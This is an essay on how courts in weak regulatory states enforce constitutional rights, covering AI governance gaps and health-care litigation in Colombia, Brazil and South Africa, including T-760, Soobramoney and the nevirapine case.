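# Rights litigation and the governance of AI in weak regulatory states

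## Strong courts, weak regulators and the shortage of binding AI law

In rights litigation, plaintiffs ask a court to enforce a constitutional right, alone or together with a statute. Much of it concerns familiar wrongs such as an unlawful arrest or a banned newspaper. In some countries, judges hearing these suits have also decided questions that elsewhere would go to a technical agency: which medicines the state must pay for, when a utility may cut off a poor household's water and, more recently, whether a police force may scan faces in the street. Political scientists call this shift of policy decisions to the courts judicialization.

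Rights litigation over artificial intelligence (AI) tends to happen in weak regulatory states, meaning states whose agencies lack the law, money, staff or independence to set and enforce rules in a field, even if their courts are strong. Much of the world now fits this description for AI. Governments use software to match faces, score families and allocate benefits, and few have an office that checks whether the software works.

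### The three tasks of regulation

Writing rules is only part of regulation. In *The Government of Risk* (2001), Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin divided regulation into three tasks, which Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019) lists as standard setting, information gathering and behaviour modification. Scott's *Regulation in the Age of Governance* draws on the same book to describe any system of control as a loop in which someone sets a goal, someone monitors what happens, and a gap between the two triggers action to close it. With milk, for example, the standard is a limit on bacteria, inspectors gather information by taking samples, and fines or closures change dairies' behaviour.

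A regulatory agency can fail in any of three ways even where the courts work normally. It fails at setting standards when the legislature has given it no power to write binding rules, or when it keeps a rule that no longer fits. It fails at gathering information when it has no inspectors, or no right to examine the system it oversees. It fails at changing behaviour when it knows about a problem but there are no consequences.

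Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe a Latin American government's system that scores 3.9 million children for risk. Their organisation, Eticas, audited it in 2019 and 2020 and concluded that it worked in practice as a detector of poverty. The auditors also found that, at the alert threshold, the system had missed roughly one in four of the children whom the state did separate from their families. The institutions behind the audit received the findings in March 2020 and never published them, and Eticas assumes that the system is still running.

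Courts also have a role in ordinary regulation, but they usually act last. In most rich countries, as Scott explains, legislatures write the rules, departments and specialist agencies monitor compliance, and only a court can impose a formal sanction, once the monitoring body or somebody else brings it a case. (The United States is unusual in often giving all three tasks to one agency.) In a weak regulatory state, a case can reach the judge with none of that earlier work done. The court then has to take the standard from the constitution and the information from the claimant, and rely on its own order to change the behaviour. These are awkward substitutes, because a right to privacy doesn't specify a maximum error rate for a face-matching system, a claimant mostly knows about her own case, and an order may bind only the parties.

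### Regulators and courts in the South

Most theory about regulators comes from the United States and Europe. In *Understanding the rise of the regulatory state of the South*, Dubash and Morgan (2012) used studies of water, electricity and telecoms agencies in India, Colombia, Brazil and the Philippines to examine what differs elsewhere. Two of the three conditions they identified are outside pressure and intense conflict over distribution. International financial institutions pushed governments to create regulatory agencies, which often never took root in local politics. Where many households have no piped water, a decision about tariffs also affects who gets water at all. Dubash and Morgan describe regulation in these settings as "too important to be left to the regulators", and people who lose from a decision go to court or protest.

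Their remaining condition is limited state capacity, which they divide into "thin" capacity (budget, personnel and training) and "thick" capacity (the ability to deal with many groups at once and to balance growth, efficiency and redistribution among them). The distinction is useful for AI because an agency with the budget to hire ten data scientists may still be unable to resist the interior ministry that bought the cameras.

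Courts play different roles in this setting. In Indian telecoms, Thiruvengadam and Joshi (2012), in *Judiciaries as crucial actors in Southern regulatory systems*, found the Supreme Court more interested in strengthening newly created regulators than in asserting its own authority over disputes. That runs against the usual Northern advice that judges should have little or no role in regulation. Colombian judges have acted more as a counterweight. Urueña (2012), in *The rise of the constitutional regulatory state in Colombia*, describes an empowered judiciary checking the spread of market-minded regulation in the water sector, and López-Murcia, in *Regulatory Agencies and Courts in the South*, attributes the overlap between court and regulator there to a precarious legislature, a constitution "thick" with social rights and an activist judiciary. These single-sector studies show that a strong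 court can support a weak agency or work around it, but not which is more common.

The word "weak" applies to agencies in a given field, never to a whole country, since two agencies in the same capital can differ widely. UNSW's *The Challenge* (2018) recounts that Dubash and Morgan listed six factors, including redistributive politics and crisis, that shape where an agency falls between good governance and openness to political persuasion.

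South Africa is a clear example of a country with weak AI policy but stronger legal and public institutions. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), which covers 135 countries, gave it 10.8 out of 100 for AI policy and 62.7 for the wider conditions that support good governance, such as the rule of law and access to public information. Brazil, whose judges have long ordered the state to pay for medicines, ranks eleventh overall, just ahead of Spain. Colombia ranks one place above the United States. The rankings partly reward governments for having documents, so they don't prove that agencies are effective, but they do show that it is too simple to describe these countries as lawless and dependent on their judges.

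### Rights and remedies

A constitutional right is an entitlement in a country's highest law, such as the right to privacy, equality or health. In *Rights in the Digital Age*, Müller (2025) notes that constitutional rights are stronger than ordinary legal claims because constitutional provisions take precedence over ordinary laws and are harder to amend. Litigants therefore do not have to wait for an AI statute. If the constitution protects privacy, for example, it already binds a police force that buys a facial recognition system.

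Constitutional rights traditionally restrain the state, and courts differ on how far to extend them to private companies. Lawyers call this extension horizontal application. Müller favours it for technology companies that have taken on powers resembling a state's.

Courts usually enforce rights in steps. The claimant identifies a law, a decision or a failure to act, and names the right it infringes. If the judge agrees that the right has been limited, the government typically must show that the limit serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than that aim requires. Lawyers call this test proportionality. If the government fails to justify the limit, the court grants a remedy. It can strike down a rule, forbid a practice, order an agency to provide a service or require the government to submit a plan.

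The remedy matters as much as the verdict, because an individual remedy benefits only the person who sued, as Colombia's water disputes show. A 1994 statute and the national water regulator's rules both require providers to disconnect a household after three months without payment. The Constitutional Court has nevertheless held that vulnerable people have a right to a minimum essential level of water, and judges across the country have followed it. As López-Murcia recounts in Panoramas' *Regulatory agencies and courts global south*, providers therefore cut households off to comply with the regulator, then reconnected some of them to comply with a judge, while families that never sued stayed disconnected. The regulator maintained that it could not change the rule without new legislation, and took nearly two decades after the first rulings to send the responsible minister a draft bill.

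A structural remedy instead requires a public body to change a policy or system, often under continuing court supervision. In late 2016 the same court ruled on damage to the Atrato River from illegal mining, deforestation and pollution. According to *Constitutional law, ecosystems and Indigenous peoples in Colombia*, the judges declared the river a legal subject, tied its rights to those of the Indigenous and Afrodescendant communities along it, and devised a collaborative scheme for governing it. The ruling could benefit everyone along the river, including people who had not gone to court.

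Supervision of this kind can last for years. In health, the court ordered the responsible ministry to report annually on the number of lawsuits over the problems the court had identified, and to explain why if the number had not fallen. In a 2025 order, the court was still dealing with variables that it had required the ministry to include in its figures since 2016 (Corte Constitucional, 2025).

### The tutela and public interest litigation

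Many of the cases that follow use one of two procedures. The first, Colombia's tutela, is a fast, informal action that lets anyone ask a judge to protect a fundamental right. It comes from Article 86 of the 1991 constitution. Sur's *El decreto 0799 de 2025 sobre reparto de tutelas* notes that, under this article, people must be able to use the tutela at any time and in any place. The claimant needs no lawyer. The judge has ten days to decide, and the order takes effect at once, even if the losing side appeals. Every tutela then goes to the Constitutional Court, which picks a small number for review and uses them to set doctrine.

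Article 86 also limits the tutela. A claimant can use it only if she has no other adequate judicial route, unless she needs temporary protection from irreparable harm. She can use it against private parties only in certain situations, such as when they provide a public service or when she is subordinate to them or defenceless against them.

Colombians file many tutelas because the process is easy to access. Thompson (2026), in *Use of Tutela to Access Health Increases in Colombia*, cites figures from the country's Ombudsman of about 312,500 health tutelas in 2025, 17.9% more than the year before and about a third of all tutelas. That implies roughly 900,000 tutelas of all kinds that year, in a country of some 50 million people.

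In public interest litigation, a person sues on behalf of the public or a group and need not have been personally harmed. Indian judges developed the best-known version from the late 1970s onwards, sometimes accepting a letter as a petition. The constitutions of South Africa and Kenya expressly allow a person to go to court in the public interest. This is an advantage in cases about software, because people often do not know that a system has scored or scanned them.

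In one example of this procedure, two civil-society organisations, ODIA and CELS, challenged the constitutionality of a facial recognition system in Buenos Aires that the city could lawfully use only to find fugitives. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, technical examinations that the court ordered in 2022 documented queries on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the case ended with a declaration that the system was unconstitutional.

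The type of procedure does not strictly determine the remedy. Most tutelas end in an order for one person, but the Atrato case, which led to much broader orders, also began as a tutela.

### How much binding AI law exists

The index by Adams and colleagues is the broadest attempt so far to measure the gap in AI law. Researchers in each country looked for government frameworks, which could be anything from statutes to strategies and guidelines, on 17 topics, including children's rights, impact assessments, redress and public procurement. Each topic on which a country had an active framework counted as one case. In the Global South, 78% of these cases were non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North. The data cover November 2023 through September 2025. The index follows the United Nations division between developed and developing economies, which places Singapore and Saudi Arabia in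 the South.

The 78% is a share of country-topic pairs, not of laws, so a single document can count many times. Peru's Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM, the broadest binding instrument in the South, covers 13 topics. The researchers also counted data protection law as a binding framework where it deals with automated decisions, as Ethiopia's does.

The percentage also leaves out every topic on which a country has no framework whatsoever, and in several regions that is most of them.

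| Region | Binding framework | Non-binding only | No framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 5% | 16% | 79% |
| Asia and Oceania | 8% | 32% | 59% |
| Caribbean | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| Europe | 46% | 26% | 29% |
| Middle East | 3% | 46% | 51% |
| Northern America | 56% | 26% | 18% |
| South and Central America | 15% | 29% | 56% |

*Share of country-topic pairs, from Adams and colleagues. Northern America is Canada and the United States only. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.*

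Southern countries now cover an average of 4.7 topics, up from 2.5 in the first edition of the index, while Northern countries cover 11.1. Given the non-binding shares, a typical Southern country has binding rules on about one of the 17 topics, and a typical Northern country on about six.

The South is not catching up either. Adams and colleagues recorded 76 gains in enforceability between the two editions, 67 of them in Northern countries. Of those 67, 51 came from the European Union's AI Act and other EU regulations taking effect across 21 member states. Without them, the North's lead shrinks to 16 gains against nine, but the imbalance per country is still large, because the index covers 98 Southern countries and only about 16 Northern ones outside the EU.

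These figures concern standards. On information, only 18% of countries require public bodies to disclose the algorithmic systems they use, and none of the 39 African countries in the index does. On changing behaviour, 104 countries have some active framework, but the researchers found independent oversight bodies in just 28. They found training courses and workshops in 70.

In a paper that Eticas released in July 2026, Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked back over ten years for published audits and lighter assessments of systems in use. They found fewer than 20 across Latin America and the Caribbean, Africa, and South and Southeast Asia, or between 10 and 15 by the strictest definition. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone, and no comparable inventory exists for the other regions.

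An audit here means a structured, independent assessment of a specific system in or near use. It must examine the training data, the model's behaviour or its effects, and produce documented findings. Journalism, advocacy and national "AI readiness" studies do not qualify. The auditor may work for the operator or a funder, or be an outsider.

The exact number is uncertain. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe only six published audits individually, and three of those tested commercial face or speech recognition services in India, not government systems. Eticas is also paid to conduct audits and argues that funders should require more of them. Still, the conclusion would hold even if the true total were several times higher. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no published audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. One of the six, the examination of the Buenos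 Aires system, was done because a court ordered it.

Researchers disagree about why the gap persists, and the answer affects what judges could do about it. Adams and colleagues argue that governments hesitate to bind powerful technology companies because they want investment and access to the infrastructure those companies dominate. Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a lack of money, and argue that skilled auditors would appear if anyone with leverage insisted on audits and paid for them. While AI bills are still pending in the legislature, a court can order a ministry to open its files or to switch off a system until somebody has checked it, though it cannot improve a country's bargaining position or fund a profession. Judges in several countries have already stood in for a missing regulator in health care, long enough for researchers to measure the results. How far can courts govern AI where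 legislatures lag, and who gains and who loses when they try?

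## How courts came to regulate health care

In September 2005 a mother in Cali, Colombia, sued a health insurer that had refused to pay for a cochlear implant that a specialist had prescribed for her profoundly deaf ten-year-old son. The only reason the insurer gave was that the implant was not in the compulsory health plan, the official list of services that every insurer had to provide. The mother put the price at 60 to 70 million pesos, more than six years of the father's wages. Her case, which shows how a dispute over one patient can turn into health policy, was one of 22 that Colombia's Corte Constitucional later decided together in *Sentencia T-760/08* (2008), usually known as T-760.

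### From one refusal to a general rule

The mother filed a tutela on 19 September, relying on her son's rights to life, health and a dignified existence. Ten working days later, the first judge turned her down because the specialist did not belong to the insurer's network, an objection the insurer had never raised. In November an appeal judge upheld the decision, finding that the case did not satisfy the "sub-rules" of constitutional precedent. The Constitutional Court then took up the case and in June 2006 ordered the insurer to have a specialist examine the boy within a month and to provide whatever treatment he turned out to need. Two years later it overturned the ruling against him.

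The sub-rules matter more than the result. A judge in Cali applied them as a checklist, which judges in Bogotá, rather than a ministry or legislature, had assembled from earlier disputes of the same kind. Under the version the Corte Constitucional restated in 2008, an insurer must provide a service outside the plan if the treating doctor considers it necessary and the patient cannot afford it. If the prescription comes from an outside specialist, the insurer can reject it only for medical reasons specific to that patient.

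Health ministries normally write rules like this, after weighing what treatments cost and what they achieve. In Colombia the rule grew out of individual cases. One patient won a claim, others filed the same one, and judges cited the earlier ruling until everyone involved could predict the outcome.

Judges also made rules about unapproved medicines. Gutiérrez Silva (2025), in *Judicialization of Health Rights in Colombia and Brazil*, describes a line of judgments in which the Constitutional Court generally refused experimental drugs, but held that a drug is not experimental merely because the authorities have not approved it. The treating doctor decides whether the best available evidence is sufficient, a judgment the national drug agency would normally make.

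The reimbursement rules helped keep the lawsuits coming. An insurer that lost a case over a service outside the plan could claim the cost back from a public fund, Fosyga, though the fund often paid late. The insurer in Cali asked the judge to authorise this if he ruled against it. Because a court order let insurers recover the cost, they had little reason to approve such services before somebody sued. In T-760 the court tried to change this incentive by letting an insurer recover only half the cost if its internal committee had refused a service that a judge later ordered.

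### Brazil: one medicine at a time

Brazil adopted its constitution in 1988, after two decades of military rule. Article 196 makes health a "right of all and duty of the State", and the country built a free national health service, the SUS, to fulfil that duty. *Judicialization of health in Brazil and Colombia*, by d'Ávila, Andrade and Aith, dates the rise in lawsuits over health care in both countries to the 1990s.

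A typical Brazilian suit asks for one medicine for one patient. Ferraz reports in *Health in the Courts of Latin America* that claims are overwhelmingly individual and that courts are very receptive to them. The public system has not adopted a significant share of the medicines requested, often because they failed to meet its criteria for setting priorities.

Suing is harder in Brazil than in Colombia. Anyone who needs treatment can bring a claim, but only through a lawyer. The case starts in a local court and can go through four levels up to the Supreme Federal Tribunal, a process Ferraz calls lengthy and costly. In practice, though, public defenders represent poor people free of charge where such an office exists, and a judge can order the authorities to supply the medicine at the outset, so a patient may receive it years before the appeals end. Brazilian law also allows a collective suit,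 the public civil action, in some health cases, but individual suits are more common.

Article 196 of Brazil's constitution does not list approved drugs or explicitly limit care to available resources, so a judge who took it at face value had no obvious ground for refusing what a doctor had prescribed. Many judges separately reasoned this way. Although no court set out to do so, their rulings created a second, unwritten list of medicines alongside the official one, available to patients who sued.

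Estimates of how many people sued differ by a factor of ten. d'Ávila and colleagues cite 1,778,269 health cases in 2018 and 2,228,531 in 2019, using figures from the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts. Gutiérrez Silva cites between 702,739 and 1,293,625 from 2014 to 2019, or about 117,000 to 216,000 a year. The council's totals probably include cases still open from earlier years, and perhaps suits against private insurers. Both series stop in 2019, so they are evidence of the scale of litigation only up to that year.

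### Colombia: from mass tutelas to T-760

Article 49 of Colombia's 1991 constitution guarantees everyone access to services that promote, protect and restore health. Health was originally classed as a social right, and people can file a tutela only to protect fundamental rights, so judges at first protected health by linking it to the right to life. By 2008 the Constitutional Court was calling health a fundamental right in itself.

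Because anyone can bring a tutela, the claimants in the 22 joined cases included patients, parents, a human rights official in Cartagena who sued on behalf of a young woman, and an insurer, Sanitas, which wanted the ministry to explain its own reimbursement procedure. A judge could order a scan, an operation or a drug, and could order the authorities to pay for a patient's travel and lodging.

The health system gave people many grounds to sue. Law 100 of 1993 had created two insurance schemes, a contributory one for people who paid in from their earnings and a subsidised one for the poor. Insurers in both received a fixed annual sum for each member, which in 2007 averaged 404,215 pesos in the contributory scheme and 227,578 in the subsidised one. The subsidised plan also covered less. The law required the government to bring it up to the contributory level before 2001, but the government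 had not done so.

Three judges of the Constitutional Court decided T-760 on 31 July 2008. They had joined 22 cases to get as full a sample as possible of the problems that drove people to court. Nine concerned whether the health plan covered an artificial lens for the eye. In eleven others, lower judges had ruled against the claimant and the court reversed them all, so even a well-established rule did not guarantee that every judge would rule for the claimant.

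The judges then ruled, on several grounds, that the regulatory failures behind these cases themselves violated the right to health. Nobody was sure what the plan included, which caused disputes and delay. The state had left the two plans unequal for 15 years, with no programme or timetable for merging them. And most of the successful health suits concerned services already in the plan, which the insurers had already been paid to provide.

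When a patient sued for a service already in the plan, the judge was enforcing coverage rather than inventing it. The standard and the funding existed, but no one else was making the insurer comply, so the judge did an inspector's job, one patient at a time.

The health regulation commission that Congress created in 2007 had not started work when the court ruled, and an older council was still carrying out its functions. The court declined to design a different health system because it considered that a matter for the legislature. It addressed its orders to the bodies with the legal power to fix each problem.

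| Order | Addressed to | Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Regulation commission | Revise the whole plan and state clearly what it includes, excludes and will add later | 1 February 2009 |
| 18 | Regulation commission | Update the plan regularly and explain each change | At least once a year |
| 19 | Ministry | Make insurers report the prescribed services they refuse, with reasons | Quarterly, from 1 February 2009 |
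| 20 | Ministry and health superintendency | Identify the insurers and clinics that refuse most often | 31 October 2008 |
| 21 | Regulation commission | Give children in both schemes the same plan | 1 October 2009 |
| 22 | Regulation commission | Produce a programme and timetable for merging the adult plans | 1 February 2009 |
| 23 | Ministry and regulation commission | Have insurers' committees consider other services outside the plan, as well as medicines | Five days |
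| 26 | Ministry and Fosyga | Clear the backlog of reimbursement claims | Half by 15 March 2009, the rest by 1 July |
| 29 | Ministry | Reach universal coverage, or justify a new date | Before January 2010 |
| 30 | Ministry | Count the tutelas over these problems and explain any failure to reduce them | Yearly, from 1 February 2009 |

*Selected orders from T-760, from Corte Constitucional.*

Several orders came with a fallback in case the government did not act. If the commission was not in place by 1 November 2008, the older council would have to do its work. If nobody had merged the children's plans by October 2009, the contributory plan would apply to every child. A missed payment deadline would trigger a general compensation mechanism for half of the overdue claims. These fallbacks are probably the cleverest part of the judgment, because a court has few ways to make a ministry write a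 regulation but can say what the law will be if the ministry doesn't.

The court let the regulator decide what the plan would cover. It accepted that the plan need not be an "infinite" basket of services, and that the regulator could remove a treatment if it gave specific reasons and used the money for more urgent needs. The regulator also had to give doctors' and patients' organisations a real part in the decisions.

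Supervision took years. In April 2009 the Corte Constitucional assigned three judges to a special follow-up chamber. When the ministry was asked about the children's plans that year, it replied with what the court recorded as a "plan of activities". In the Corte Constitucional's *Auto 110/11* (2011), the judges called a public hearing at which officials had to account for their progress on updating and merging the plans. The government merged the plans, completing the merger for adults by July 2012.

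The chamber later began grading compliance. Rama Judicial's *Seguimiento tutela T-760 del 2008*, the judiciary's own follow-up page, lists a "medium" grade in 2016 for updating the plan and a "low" one for the yearly report on tutelas. It also lists a "low" grade in 2017 for the order on insurers' committees, which had a five-day deadline in 2008.

The judges had hoped better regulation would make suing unnecessary, though they warned that the number of tutelas was an incomplete measure of whether people enjoyed the right to health. By that measure, the reform has gone badly. Gutiérrez Silva cites health ministry figures of about 2.4 million tutelas between 2000 and 2021, an average of about 110,000 a year. d'Ávila and colleagues report 207,734 for 2018. The Ombudsman's figures imply roughly 265,000 in 2024, before the number rose to about 312,500 in 2025.

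Blaming the judgment for all of this would be unfair. Gutiérrez Silva expected the number to rise because large insurers were failing, and the government had taken over or liquidated several of them. One was Saludcoop, the defendant in five of the 22 cases.

### South Africa: from dialysis to nevirapine

South Africa's 1996 constitution grants a more qualified right to health care. Section 27(1) gives everyone the right of access to health care services, but section 27(2) requires the state only to take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to realise that right progressively. Section 27(3) forbids the refusal of emergency medical treatment and contains no such qualification.

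Thiagraj Soobramoney, a 41-year-old unemployed man, had irreversible kidney failure, diabetes and heart disease. He had paid for private dialysis until his money ran out, and a state hospital in Durban refused to treat him. The hospital had 20 dialysis machines, enough for about 60 patients, and was using them to treat 85. Under its guidelines, people with chronic kidney failure qualified only if they were eligible for a transplant. About 30% of these patients met the guidelines, but Soobramoney did not because of his heart disease. He sued in July 1997 and had lost in South Africa's highest constitutional court by late November.

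Chaskalson, the president of the court, wrote the leading judgment in *Soobramoney v Minister of Health (KwaZulu-Natal)* (1997). He held that an emergency is a sudden catastrophe, such as a serious accident, and that needing dialysis two or three times a week for life is not one. The patient could therefore rely only on the limited right in sections 27(1) and 27(2).

Chaskalson then considered the cost of treating everyone in Soobramoney's position, which a judge deciding a single tutela rarely had to do. If the state owed dialysis to Soobramoney, it owed it to all of them, at about 60,000 rand per patient a year, and the same principle would cover other expensive treatments. The province had overspent its health budget by 152 million rand the year before and expected to overspend by 700 million. Nobody had argued that the hospital's guidelines were unreasonable or that it had applied them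 unfairly. A court, Chaskalson wrote, "will be slow to interfere" with rational decisions that the responsible authorities take in good faith. Albie Sachs, who agreed with the result, added that rationing life-prolonging treatment is an integral part of a human rights approach to health care.

This left it unclear what use the right had. Scott and Alston argued in *Adjudicating Constitutional Priorities in a Transnational Context* that the reasoning would be problematic if the court repeated it in later cases. They had in mind *Grootboom*, a housing claim by some 900 people that was then before the courts. In 2000 the Constitutional Court upheld the claim because the housing programme in the Cape Town area made no reasonable provision for people with no land and no roof over their heads.

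*Grootboom* gave the court a more demanding test, now known as reasonableness review. The judges ask whether the government's programme is balanced and flexible, whether it excludes a significant part of society, and whether it ignores the people whose needs are most urgent. If it leaves people out, they check the government's reasons against the evidence. They accept that the government could have chosen many other programmes, and they do not decide which would be best.

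The Constitutional Court of South Africa applied this test to medicine in *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign* (2002). The case concerned nevirapine, an antiretroviral drug that lowers the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby during birth. Treatment took one tablet for the mother and a few drops for the child. The manufacturer had offered the drug to the government free for five years. The government estimated that 70,000 children a year were contracting HIV from their mothers, yet it confined the drug to two research sites in each province, which together covered about a tenth of births in public hospitals. Doctors elsewhere in the public sector could not prescribe it, although private doctors could.

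The Treatment Action Campaign, an organisation of AIDS activists, had been pressing the health minister since 1999. In August 2001 it sued, joined by the doctor Haroon Saloojee and the Children's Rights Centre. None of the three needed the drug, and Judge Botha described the suit as a class action in the High Court judgment, *Treatment Action Campaign v Minister of Health*. He ruled for the campaigners in December, and the Constitutional Court dismissed the government's appeal in July 2002, less than eleven months after the suit began.

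The government gave four reasons for the restriction, and the Constitutional Court of South Africa tested each against the evidence:

- **Effectiveness.** Officials said that breastfeeding would undo the benefit. The scientific material from both sides showed that it infected some babies but not all, so the drug would still save many lives.
- **Resistance.** The virus might become resistant to the drug. The judges found that resistance was likely to be temporary, and a risk well worth running given how few infected children survived.
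- **Safety.** The national medicines regulator had approved the drug for this use, the World Health Organization recommended it, and the government was already giving it to thousands of mothers at its own sites.
- **Capacity.** Many hospitals could not offer the full package of counselling, formula milk and follow-up. That was true, but it was no reason to withhold the drug from hospitals that already had testing and counselling.

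The judges could reject the safety argument partly because South Africa's medicines agency, which was competent in this field, had already done the scientific work. The health ministry was refusing to act on the agency's findings.

The case also differed from Soobramoney's, which had failed because of the cost of treating everyone in his position. Here the drug was free and the claim covered only hospitals with the necessary facilities, so treating everyone in the same position would add no significant cost. According to ESCR-Net's *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign (TAC)*, the court ordered the government to make nevirapine available beyond the research sites, provide counsellors, and take reasonable steps to extend testing and counselling throughout the public sector. Mail & Guardian's *Court rules for nevirapine* (2002) reported that Chaskalson said this structural remedy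 would require the government to revise its policy. Unlike the Colombian judges six years later, the court did not keep the case under its supervision.

The court refused to rule that everyone is entitled at once to a "minimum core" of each social right. Two organisations that had joined the case had argued for this, using an idea developed by a United Nations committee. The judges replied that the state could not give everyone even a core service immediately, and that courts lack the means to work out what the core should contain or how best to spend public money. Under the ruling, a minimum core might help to show that a policy is unreasonable, but nobody can sue to receive it.

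### Why the countries diverged

The cost of suing is the obvious explanation, and the numbers roughly support it. In 2018 Colombians filed about four health suits for every 1,000 people. Brazil, where claimants need a lawyer, had between 0.6 and one per 1,000 a year on the lower set of figures. If the National Council of Justice's totals were all new suits, however, Brazil's rate would be well above Colombia's, so the comparison depends on what the council was counting. South Africa's Constitutional Court had heard only three social rights claims by the middle of 2002, including the nevirapine case.

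Poor health services do not fully explain why people sue over health care. d'Ávila and colleagues attribute the suits to a gap between constitutions that promised broad rights and governments that cut spending and turned to private providers. But Ferraz points to Costa Rica, where the government spends about 7% of national income on health, against barely 4% in Brazil, and people are healthier. Costa Rica still has thousands of health cases, and anyone there can petition the Supreme Court directly without a lawyer. Unmet needs give people a reason to sue, but easy access to the courts seems able to produce a great deal of litigation even where the health system works fairly well.

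What a claimant has to prove also matters, perhaps as much as the cost. In Colombia a prescription and evidence of a low income could be enough. In South Africa after 1997, a patient could not win just by showing that he would die without treatment. He had to prove that the state's policy was unreasonable, which takes evidence about budgets, staffing and other patients. The nevirapine campaigners filed statements from specialists in fields ranging from paediatrics to economics. An organisation can gather such evidence, but someone who needs dialysis three times a week probably cannot.

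The remedies then reinforced the difference, because the next patient still had a reason to sue after an individual order but not after a structural one. T-760 was an attempt to move Colombia from the individual pattern to the structural one, but individual suits remained available and cheap, and Gutiérrez Silva still describes the litigation as "persistent, reactive and repetitive".

The better approach depends partly on whom the judges are dealing with. Ferraz discusses a scheme by the legal scholar Christopher Newdick, who sorts health rulings by whether they protect individuals or the community, and whether they grant a treatment or only require a proper decision. Newdick thinks granting treatments to individuals is generally the hardest approach to defend, because somebody else loses the resources. He makes an exception where judges have little reason to trust the people who allocate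 those resources. Soobramoney's hospital had published criteria and followed them. Many Colombian insurers, by contrast, were refusing services they had already been paid to provide, so deferring to them would have meant accepting a breach of the rules.

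## What health litigation did to fairness and to the health system

Newdick objected that when courts grant treatments one patient at a time, somebody else loses the resources. Researchers have been trying to test that claim for nearly two decades, mostly in Brazil. They have learned a good deal about who sues and for which drugs, because court files record both, but far less about who loses. A patient whose clinic cut its hours, for example, doesn't appear in those files.

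Critics make two arguments that people often confuse. The first, queue-jumping, is that when two patients need the same treatment, the one who sued gets it first. This argument applies even when money plays no part. If a hospital has ten operating slots a week and a judge awards one to a litigant, everyone else moves back a place. The second, displacement, is that an order for an expensive drug uses up money the health service would have spent on something else. The people who lose out may have a different illness, live in a different town and never hear of the case.

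### The charge that litigation favours the better-off

Ferraz (2009) combined both arguments in an influential criticism, *The right to health in the courts of Brazil*. He wrote that most Brazilian judges read the constitution as entitling each person to the most advanced treatment available, whatever it cost. No health budget can pay for that for everyone, so the right can last only as long as most people don't claim it. Those who do claim it gain a privilege because they reached a judge, whether or not they were sicker or poorer than the rest.

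Ferraz collected the studies then available on who reached a judge, many of them from São Paulo. In all but one, private lawyers represented most of the claimants. Two research teams mapped claimants' addresses. One found 63% of its sample in the parts of the city with the least social exclusion, and the other found 74% in the three least vulnerable of six zones. Fernanda Terrazas interviewed 160 people who won their cases in the state of São Paulo. More than 80% had finished secondary school, compared with 39.2% of the state's population.

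The address data mean little because Ferraz doesn't report what share of all residents live in the three better zones. If most of them do, 74% would be unremarkable. The schooling figure is stronger evidence because it has a baseline, and a gap of 40 points is hard to dismiss, though it comes from a small sample in Brazil's richest state.

Ferraz examined displacement by comparing spending on court orders with the budget for a vaccination programme. In 2008 the state of São Paulo spent about R$400 million (US$200 million) on court orders for some 35,000 claimants. The federal health ministry had just announced that it would spend roughly the same amount on vaccinating all 3.2 million children born in Brazil each year against pneumococcal bacteria, but for lack of money the programme would not be fully running until 2010. The court orders cost about R$11,400 per claimant, compared with R$125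 per child for the vaccinations. A national primary care programme that served 82 million people cost even less, about R$24 per person in 2006.

The comparison shows the scale of the problem, but it doesn't show that the court orders took money from the vaccines, because the orders were paid from a state budget and the vaccines from the federal one. Ferraz acknowledged that nobody could say how much harm litigation did without research on what the money would otherwise have bought. A high cost per patient doesn't prove that litigation did harm either. Brazil's AIDS programme cost about R$9,600 for each of its 135,000 patients, not far below the figure for the court orders, but the legislature had chosen to provide those drugs to everyone with the disease.

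### The lawsuits from Rio Grande do Sul

Brazilian officials made the same charge more bluntly. David Uip, health secretary of the state of São Paulo, called the lawsuits "a kind of Robin Hood in reverse". Biehl, Socal and Amon (2016) tested this claim in the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul, which had more health suits than the next four states combined. They took every sixth medicine suit filed against the state in 2008, starting from a random one. After removing miscoded files, they had 1,262 suits out of about 8,600.

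About a third of the plaintiffs were retired and a fifth were unemployed. Fewer than 5% had professional, administrative or technical jobs. Public defenders, who serve people earning up to three times the minimum wage, represented 57% of the plaintiffs, and private lawyers represented 32%. About 92% of the cases came from outside the state capital, Porto Alegre. That is only slightly more than the 87% or so that an even spread of lawsuits would have given, since about one in eight of the state's people lived in the capital.

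The drugs also differed from the stereotype. Of the 3,468 medicines requested, 56% were already on an official list, and 41% of plaintiffs requested only listed drugs. The most common requests included drugs for asthma, high cholesterol and high blood pressure, and the median value of the treatment requested in a suit was $185 a month. Of the 820 plaintiffs who wanted drugs that required a formal application, 481 had applied before suing. Judges granted an immediate order in full in 93.4% of the suits and refused one in 3%.

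Biehl and colleagues also looked for signs that a few lawyers or doctors were organising the suits, perhaps on behalf of drug companies. The 407 plaintiffs with private lawyers had 311 lawyers between them. Most of these lawyers, and most of the 851 doctors who supplied evidence, appeared only once. But the sample included only every sixth case, so a lawyer who filed six suits would appear about once. The busiest lawyer appeared 23 times, which suggests well over 100 suits that year. The drugs most often requested in that lawyer's suits, though, were two asthma medicines that the state was already supposed to supply.

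Whether the litigants were rich or poor depends partly on the state. Biehl and colleagues suspect that strong public institutions, such as a public defender's office with wide reach, make it possible for poor people to sue. If they are right, litigation may reduce inequality within one state while doing little for poor patients in another where no public defender is available.

The researchers also disagree about who counts as poor. The minimum wage in Rio Grande do Sul was about $304 a month in 2008, and somebody earning $900, about three times that, could qualify for a public defender. Biehl and colleagues, who had no data on income, treat having a defender as a sign of poverty. Ferraz, who was asking whether litigation reaches the poorest two-fifths of Brazilians, had argued seven years earlier that this sign was unreliable because middle-class claimants were increasingly using public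 lawyers, especially to obtain expensive drugs. The same claimant could therefore count as evidence that litigation serves the poor in Biehl's study and as evidence that it misses the worst-off in Ferraz's.

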